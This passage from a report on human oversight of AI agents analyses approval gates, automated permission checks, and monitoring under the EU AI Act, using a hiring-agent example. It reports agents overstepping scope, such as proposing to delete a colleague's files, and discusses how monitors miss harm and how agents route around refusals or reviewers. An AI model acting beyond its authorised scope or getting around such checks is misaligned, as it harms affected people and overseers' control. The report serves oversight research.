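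#### How the agenda fits Article 14

Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology that connects the agenda to the agent and match them to the abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act.

| Requirement | What it means | Ability under Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | People can compare what the agent did, over many actions, with the agenda | (a) Understand and monitor the system |
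| Articulability | The agenda can express reasons with exceptions and priorities, not just a flat list of rules | (c) Interpret the output |
| Modifiability | Revisions reach the agent reliably and in time | (d) Override and (e) stop, together with tripwires and hand-offs to a person |

The table has no entry for item (b), awareness of automation bias, and a written agenda could worsen that bias by making its author wrongly believe she has covered everything. The entries for (d) and (e) are the loosest matches. Revising the agenda on Monday doesn't override Saturday's rejection, so those two abilities depend almost entirely on the tripwires and hand-offs, which need a person to respond.

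Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that this period contains a repeated cycle of specifying, acting and inspecting, so a recruiter who writes an agenda on Friday is already overseeing a system in use. Their argument is persuasive for a firm that runs the agent every week and revises the agenda after each run, but much less so for a firm that writes its rules once and never revisits them.

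A better test seems to be what happens to the agent's decisions over the weekend, while nobody is there. If the limits hold every rejection until Monday, a person can still override each one before it affects an applicant. If the limits only steer the agent's choices and the rejection emails go out over the weekend, nobody can intervene before they affect applicants. Limits set in advance can therefore reduce how much live oversight a run needs, and for harmless work they may reduce it to almost nothing. But on their own they probably don't satisfy Article 14 for an agent that rejects people.

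#### Who would answer for it

Baum and colleagues would by default make the deployer responsible for writing the agenda, and so for checking the scoring criteria on Friday. This responsibility could form part of the deployer's duties under Article 26. The provider would have to build an agent that can follow an agenda, and might supply a default agenda. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification under Article 25, which would turn the deployer into a provider. If it did, the firms that took the most care in setting limits would, perversely, take on the heaviest duties.

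They also hold the person who writes the agenda morally answerable for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she couldn't have foreseen it. She owes the people affected an explanation, though she isn't necessarily to blame. If the recruiter never specified which advert to use, she has to answer for that omission, but if she did and the agent ignored her, the agent's maker has to answer for it. In some cases both of them have to answer.

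The danger is that a firm could produce an agenda, a review schedule and a record of revisions without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework makes this easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They conclude from their own requirements that if oversight in advance is necessary for a high-risk agent and current technology can't support it, firms should wait before using that agent.

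### How limits erode

Users can often remove limits with a click, so the limits in use also differ from the ones on paper. Claude Code has traditionally asked before running a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system, but users can write standing rules that allow certain commands without asking. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by June, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

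Some of these rules are sensible, since they save users from repeatedly approving the same harmless test. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a program that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. About half of the rule-writers gave up the limit almost entirely if the percentages cover only them, and nearly all did if the percentages cover all users.

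A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that switches permission prompts off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in showing that prompts fail. It also doesn't report how many sessions ran in a sandbox, where switching prompts off is far less risky. Even so, the figures come from actual settings rather than a survey, and they make it hard to believe that users keep the limits they start with.

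When the automated check is on, Claude Code ignores standing rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. A firm that wants a limit to last should set it where the user can't remove it, such as in the credentials or the mail server. It could also make standing permissions expire with the task, so that one granted in a hurry doesn't still apply months later.

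*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or the firm's policy states.

### Choosing a level of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a developer's choice and define it as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a simple agent that runs calculations all day unsupervised can have a lot. They also separate autonomy from access to tools, so a firm can adjust one without the other. They name their five levels after the user's role.

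| Level and user's role | What the user does | In the recruitment run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The recruiter reads the applications and asks for summaries |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | They divide the applications and she corrects scores herself |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent proposes criteria and asks whether they suit the job |
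| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | The agent asks once, before it sends the rejections |
| 5. Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent does everything, and she can shut it down |

The recruiter would most likely have noticed the old advert at level 3, where she comments on the criteria before the agent uses them. At level 4 the agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for feedback. She can specify beforehand which actions need her approval, so her oversight depends on which actions she lists. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, so it suits finding free calendar slots much better than rejecting applicants. The firm can use different levels for different parts of the run.

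Their scale has no separate level for agents that delegate work to other agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds one. At its level A3, an agent may act alone within a "bounded authority envelope". At A4, the highest level, it may also delegate bounded authority to sub-agents. The distinction is useful for the recruiter, who may not have realised that she was also authorising four sub-agents.

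*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate. This is logical, but developers replace their models so often that the certifying body would have to work very fast.

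#### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out the most autonomous systems on the scale, those that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". After reviewing products and research, they conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Steps that look safe individually can combine to cause harm, and an agent that creates new code may get around a limit its developers thought was secure. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

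Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although their review lists several benefits that can grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for users. They argue that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error, or that it comes with artificial general intelligence, which might help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over such a system too.

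Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous AI as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They respond to the objection that people are a bottleneck, and that removing them would speed up progress, by saying this would leave people without a meaningful contribution. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether human involvement improves the results. They also reply to those who trust in safety testing and safeguards that these can't guarantee safety, but research on inattentive overseers shows that human oversight can't guarantee it either.

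Feng and colleagues make a more careful case for the top level. They expect its risks to usually outweigh its benefits, with two possible exceptions: work so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors, and closed environments where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet the highest level in Mitchell and colleagues' own table is a system that creates and executes new code, which coding agents do every day. The phrase about predefined constraints keeps those agents outside the proposed ban, so the argument depends on whether the constraints hold. The case against an agent that can remove its own limits is strong, because people can get most of the benefit without giving up the last barrier. It is much weaker against an agent that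 can write any code but can't leave its sandbox. The recruiter's agent could score all 400 applications in such a sandbox without her, provided that the scores stay there until she has looked at the criteria.

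## Approving plans and actions

An approval gate stops the agent until a person says yes. The recruiter has one if she must review the scoring criteria before any score leaves the sandbox. The gate gives her a lot of power, but how much she knows when she answers depends on what the agent shows her and how often it has already asked.

### What the person sees

Coding agents often request approval, and many requests are hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Users get more informative views, such as a preview of the changed lines, mainly for file edits and whole plans.

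A command's text may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of running a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, with different build instructions, the same command deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

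Caper runs an agent's command in a sealed workspace before an automated approver decides whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changed, what it tried to send and whether it read any passwords. The approver reads a short report of these effects, which would also help a human approver. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state. On tasks where an ordinary-looking tool concealed the harm, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks.

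Nobody can test an email this way, because it can't be recalled once sent. The closest equivalent in an office is a draft. A useful approval request would show the recruiter that the agent will reject 390 people, 140 of them only because they have less than five years' experience, and that this requirement comes from an advert dated last year. "Send 390 emails?" would give her almost no information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

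### What the person can answer, and what a refusal does

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, lists three main ways to respond to a plan. Users can approve it and leave further approvals to an automated check, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell Claude what to change. Users who approve a plan therefore also choose how closely to supervise the rest of the run. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

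When an agent asks to take an action, the user can usually approve it, refuse it, or approve it along with later actions. Claude Code sometimes lets the user approve a command and switch to the automated check in one step, so a user who is tired of requests can stop most of them while answering one.

A refusal stops the action, but the agent normally looks for another way to finish the job. The recruiter wants this if she refuses because the letters sound too cold, but not if she means that nobody should hear from the firm yet. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had intended.

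It helps to give the reason along with the refusal, for example "Don't contact any applicant before Monday". Claude Code's automated check treats such an instruction as grounds for blocking matching actions until the user lifts it. But instructions can get lost in a long run, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule if the user needs a guarantee.

### Plans get more scrutiny than single actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. It takes this as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex.

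The figures alone don't prove that. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users also often reject a plan just to improve it, since they can say what to change when they reject it. But the gap is consistent with users having more to contribute to plans than to individual actions. The recruiter knows what the firm wants from a salesperson but probably not what a database command does.

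Even so, a vague plan such as "Score the applications against the advert" would pass without comment. The best time to ask for her approval is after the agent has read the advert and listed the criteria it found, but before it scores anybody.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives better evidence that people don't examine individual actions. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

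In the survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions unread. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve actions unread for four of the seven action types, including destructive commands and access to passwords. These findings are based on self-reports, and the survey can't establish causation.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

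Anthropic tested whether people catch a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

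The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check's rate stayed flat over a session, but the testers' rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That drop is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

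Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved and allowed 6 that people blocked. The remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so there is no sign here that people tend to notice what software misses.

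#### How far the result carries

The testers had nothing at stake, but a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, though she might also be in more of a hurry. The testers also had little special knowledge of the project, whereas a real user may know that a folder contains the only copy of something. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases like the recruiter's, where a user who knows one fact about the firm can spot the mistake.

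Anthropic also sells the product it tested. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that accounting for these problems would probably narrow it but not reverse it.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

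People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

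The two rates aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved. They also answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which should have been refused, so they didn't see a long run of harmless requests that could have made them less careful. Some of the overreach was hardly harmful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group allowed. But the result suggests that the 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention and that people might do much better with clearer, rarer requests.

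In Yan's study, reducing the number of requests didn't help by itself. When a model let eight of the actions through and asked people about the other ten, people blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules for each kind of action beforehand. They chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

### How an automated check decides

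*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate as a sequence in which rules first block dangerous actions, other rules then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. Automated checks keep most of this sequence but replace the person with another AI model.

In Claude Code, the user's own rules apply first. The software then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with some exceptions. Most other actions, such as running commands or using the web, go to the second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

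The model compares the action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of documents the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations because they could persuade the model to make a bad decision, and the documents because they might contain planted instructions.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so escalation (passing a decision to a person) is a fallback rather than the usual response to danger. If a run has no way to reach a person, Claude keeps working without taking the blocked action.

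The same mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. That makes sense for a developer who wants finished code by morning, but less so for a recruiter whose request left out what makes a good applicant. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that the check would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so this no longer affects only programmers.

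OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, described in *Auto-review*, in which a separate reviewer agent decides in place of a person whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions then stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees. OpenAI also stops a run after repeated denials, to discourage the agent from trying to get around the reviewer.

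### How often automated checks are wrong

A check can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. Its error rates vary greatly between tests, mainly because the tests contain different kinds of harm.

| Test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% | 0.4%, in a separate sample of 10,000 real actions |
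| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026: three products, requests with unstated limits | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026: same actions, limits stated | 8% to 26% | 2% to 3% |

The 17% matters because it comes from actions Claude actually tried to take at Anthropic, but it represents only nine of 52 cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). The 11% from August lies inside that range, so the two results don't conflict, nor do they show that the check improved in between. The 52 cases also exclude any harm that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

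In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite a project's history. Anthropic says the check is much better for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action. It also says the check is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review where the stakes are high.

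*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code from outside. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved. When the researchers added that only the user's files were in scope, the check blocked the same action.

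Across the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions likewise broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using stronger models didn't reliably help, but stating the limits reduced both kinds of error. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions from Claude Code, and the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. The added limits also came from the answer key, so they were more complete than what a busy user would write. But the finding makes sense, because a check that compares actions with a request can't enforce limits the request doesn't state.

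This is a serious gap for the recruiter. She told the agent to reject everybody who didn't make the shortlist, so a check would probably treat the 390 emails as what she asked for. Even if she had written "Use only the current advert", Claude Code's check doesn't read the documents the agent opens, so it might not detect which advert the agent used. Automated checks are good at catching an agent that exceeds its instructions, but much less useful when the agent carries out a mistaken task as instructed.

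### When asking is worth the interruption

People miss so much that asking them may not always be worthwhile. To calculate when it is, let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the harm in euros, d the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and c the cost of asking.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is pH. If it asks, the firm pays c for certain and still suffers the harm that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is c + p(1 − d)H. Asking is better when the second amount is smaller than the first:

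c + p(1 − d)H < pH, which simplifies to p·d·H > c

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes €10,000 of damage, and asking a person to approve an action costs €2 (about three minutes of their time at €40 an hour).

| Detection rate d | Expected harm avoided per request (p·d·H) | Cost of asking | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136, the testers' rate | €1.36 | €2 | No |
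| 0.89, the automated check's rate | €8.90 | €2 | Yes |

The break-even detection rate is 20%, which the testers didn't reach even early in a session. An automated check also costs far less than €2 per action, so it pays off at much lower risks.

The same calculation can be used to decide when to add a person behind the check. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught an extra 6 of 1,053 commands, which would be worth about 6 cents per request in this example. A €2 request would be worth its cost only if the harm exceeded roughly €350,000. Six cases are too few to make that figure reliable, and it would change a lot if the reviewer had better information.

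The general approach goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz worked on LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's emails and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar without asking. Horvitz compared the expected value of each option at every probability that she wanted help, which gives two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The thresholds change with the situation, because an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating.

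Horvitz was concerned with a program that might misread what its user wanted. He had no separate term for a user who approves without looking, so d is added here to account for that.

#### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. If they refuse a fraction f of harmless actions and each wrong refusal costs B, the condition becomes p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·B. For example, if a reviewer refuses one harmless action in 100 and each wrong refusal costs €50, this adds about 50 cents to the average cost of a request.

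Fatigue is harder to include because it makes d depend on how many requests came before. At the testers' rates, a request early in a session avoids €1.70 of expected harm, while one after 50 others avoids €0.50. If the agent asks the recruiter to approve calendar searches, its later requests about rejections are less valuable because she has less attention left for them.

The formula also treats every action as a separate risk. But the old advert affects hundreds of applicants, so the firm doesn't need 390 separate approvals, which would cost €780 at €2 each. It could instead pay €20 for the recruiter to spend half an hour checking the scoring criteria. Suppose the criteria have a one in 50 chance of being wrong, the error would cause €10,000 of harm in total, and the recruiter would notice it half the time. Her check would then avoid €100 of expected harm.

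Finally, the firm usually chooses H. It may count its legal costs and the damage to its reputation but leave out the harm to an applicant who lost a job she should have got.

### Actions that should always go to a person

Two kinds of action should go to a person whatever the formula gives for a single request.

One is an irreversible action with serious consequences. If an agent edits a file and the firm has a backup, H is only the cost of having a person restore it later. Once the agent has emailed an applicant or deleted the only copy of a record, any later intervention can at best limit the damage. Singapore's voluntary framework, published by IMDA, recommends human approval for such actions. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

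Irreversibility alone is too broad a test for when an agent should ask for approval. Sending any email is irreversible, even one that only confirms a meeting room, and an agent that asked before sending each one would soon exhaust its overseer.

The other kind is a decision that affects somebody else's rights, such as a job rejection, a refused loan or the publication of private information. The person harmed has no say in the approval, and the person approving it may gain from going ahead. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR requires meaningful human involvement in many such decisions, so a firm can't skip it just because it costs more than it saves.

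It makes sense to send the most important actions to people, even though testers in an experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. Those testers saw one odd command in a stream of routine ones. A recruiter who makes two decisions on a Monday morning, one about the criteria and one about the final list, has a very different task. She can take her time, and she knows a fact that the automated check doesn't have. The firm should still run that check on whatever she approves, since together they will catch at least as much as she does alone.

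Requiring a person to approve certain actions only works if the list of those actions stays short. The recruiter also can't have her rejections sent by Sunday unless someone is working that day to approve them. Claude Code supports such a list through rules that require a person's approval even when the automated check is on.

### Can an automated check count as oversight by "natural persons"?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies or software, can effectively oversee a high-risk system. A provider that replaces approval requests with an automated check might claim it still complies.

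There is a reasonable case for using an automated check instead of manual approval. The purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risk, and a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands does more for that purpose than a person who catches 13.6%. The article lets providers build oversight measures into the system, and it doesn't require a person to approve each action, except for remote biometric identification. People still write the request, set the rules, receive some of the difficult cases and can stop the run. If an authority insisted on manual approval, it might make the people the law is supposed to protect less safe.

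The wording of Article 14(4) makes it hard to count a second model's check as human oversight. The five abilities it lists all belong to the "natural persons" assigned to oversight, and one of them, remaining aware of automation bias, only makes sense for a human being. If a second model could fill this role, a provider could comply by having software supervise software, and the word "natural" would add nothing. The check is better understood as part of the AI system that people have to oversee.

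There is also the practical objection that a check like Claude Code's compares actions with the user's instructions, so it has no basis for questioning the instructions themselves. It won't assess whether requiring five years' experience is fair, and an applicant can't hold it accountable afterwards. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes automated monitoring as a complement to human approval, which seems right.

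The stronger argument is that an automated check isn't human oversight. But a provider can still use one for routine approvals without breaching Article 14, as long as people keep the five abilities it lists. This is probably the better design for most of an agent's run, because it saves people's attention for the decisions that need it.

An automated check alone wouldn't be enough for the recruiter's weekend example to pass this test. If the check kept blocking the agent, a request would wait safely on her screen until Monday. If the check didn't block the rejections, as seems likely, they would go out before anyone had a realistic chance to override them. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision that one model makes and another approves is still solely automated.

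## Watching an agent while it works

An automated check would probably let the recruiter's 390 rejections through, because she asked for them. If nobody looked at the scoring criteria on Friday either, the applicants' last chance is for somebody to notice the old advert on Saturday, while the agent is still working. For that to happen, the mistake has to be visible somewhere, and somebody has to look there before the agent sends the emails.

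### What there is to watch

The software around the model carries out every tool call, so it can display or record each action as it happens. A firm can also monitor the results of those actions, the time and money the agent uses, and the network traffic to and from its computer. Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a step. This text, often called a chain of thought, is the closest thing to an explanation that a person gets during a run.

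| What a person or program can watch | What it can reveal | In the recruitment run |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Steps that don't belong to the task | The agent opens an advert dated last year |
| Results | Errors and lopsided outcomes | 140 people score badly for the same reason |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent chose a step | The agent notes that the job requires five years' experience |
| Resource use | Runs that stall, repeat themselves or grow unexpectedly | Nothing unusual |
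| Network traffic | Data or messages going to the wrong place | A burst of emails, as the recruiter requested |

Resource use and network traffic are the easiest to monitor automatically, because a simple rule can compare a number, such as emails per hour, with a limit. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on similar cues, such as an unusually long run. But a run based on the wrong advert takes about as long as a correct one and sends as many emails. The mistake is visible in the actions, results and reasoning, though only somebody who knows that the firm dropped the requirement would recognise it.

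The person watching may be the user, a colleague assigned to oversee the agent, or a security team that monitors the whole firm's network and knows nothing about hiring. A software monitor can also examine a run, using fixed rules or another AI model, and alert a person when something looks wrong. Some monitors also block the action, as the automated checks on approvals do.

### How people watch coding agents

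The most detailed figures on how people supervise agents at work come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it.

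Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand (being "in the loop"), so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting (being "on the loop").

Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across model releases to over 45 minutes. Anthropic therefore suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, as well as better models. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

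These figures describe how people behave but don't measure how well they oversee the agent. Anthropic counted interruptions, not mistakes, so a user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching most of the agent's errors or very few. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is oversight in the ordinary sense. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

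The difference between new and experienced users also has several possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the rate of automatic approval could rise without anyone changing habits. Anthropic also charts automatic approval and interruptions separately, so the users who stopped approving actions aren't necessarily the ones who interrupt. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, but Anthropic has since made an automated check the default, so new users today start out differently.

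Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That suggests the agent needed less help, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The results for agents built by Anthropic's customers are less reassuring. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where an early error can spread through more steps.

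Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so this advice suits its interests, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. The study can't show that monitoring works better than approving each action, especially outside software, where an agent's work is harder to check.

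#### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop to ask for a person's input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

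Letting the agent ask questions takes little of the user's time, because she can do other work until one arrives. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The model can also ask only about problems it detects, and it would not have detected the problem with the old advert.

### How many agents one person can supervise

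A person who watches instead of approving every step could supervise several agents at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich worked out a limit on how many robots one person can operate. They assume that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it.

Neglect time, NT, is how long she can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time, IT, is the attention it then needs. Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. If a robot needs a quarter of her time, she can run four. The limit, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out, is the inverse of that share:

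N = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot she is dealing with while the others work.

Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and its longest turns last about 45 minutes. These durations can serve as rough values for NT. The interaction times below are assumptions.

| Case | NT | IT | Fan-out N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short turns, with a brief reply after each | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
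| Long turns, with a proper review | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Long turns, with a quick look | 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 |

The long turns last 60 times as long as the short ones, but a person who reviews the work properly can supervise only four agents instead of two, or ten if she skims. Longer turns usually leave more work to check, so the time she spends on each agent (IT) grows with the time it works alone (NT).

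#### Why the result is an upper bound

An agent's turn ends when it finishes or needs something, which may be long after it went wrong. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that looks effective because it is moving quickly towards its target, but is heading into a dead end. The recruiter's agent has the same problem once it opens the old advert. It may work all weekend without stopping, but she might be able to leave it alone safely for only five minutes. If checking the criteria then takes her five minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of two.

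People also misjudge how long they can look away. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on how many robots she can manage, known as fan-out, and the worse her estimate, the further she falls below that limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models of fan-out both overestimated it.

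The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time. In practice two may need it at once, so one has to wait while the supervisor helps the other, and she then has to remember what the waiting agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such delays to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. The predicted number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the system called on the operator only for exceptions, it fell by 36%.

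Those reductions would cut the ten agents in the table to between three and six. The percentages come from drones, so they are only a rough guide for office agents. Catching up may well take more effort in an office, where one person might supervise a hiring agent, a travel agent and an invoicing agent that each work under different rules. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of regaining context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

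The formula is most useful for spotting arrangements that can't work. If a firm names one employee to oversee 50 agents, it assumes that each agent needs at most one minute of attention in every 50, that agents never queue for attention, and that the employee needs no time to catch up on what an agent has been doing.

### Monitors that alert a person

When one person oversees more agents than she can follow, something has to determine which one she looks at. Olsen and Goodrich compare her to a guard with many security cameras and one screen. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard may miss a quick break-in. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, it will keep showing waving trees on a windy night.

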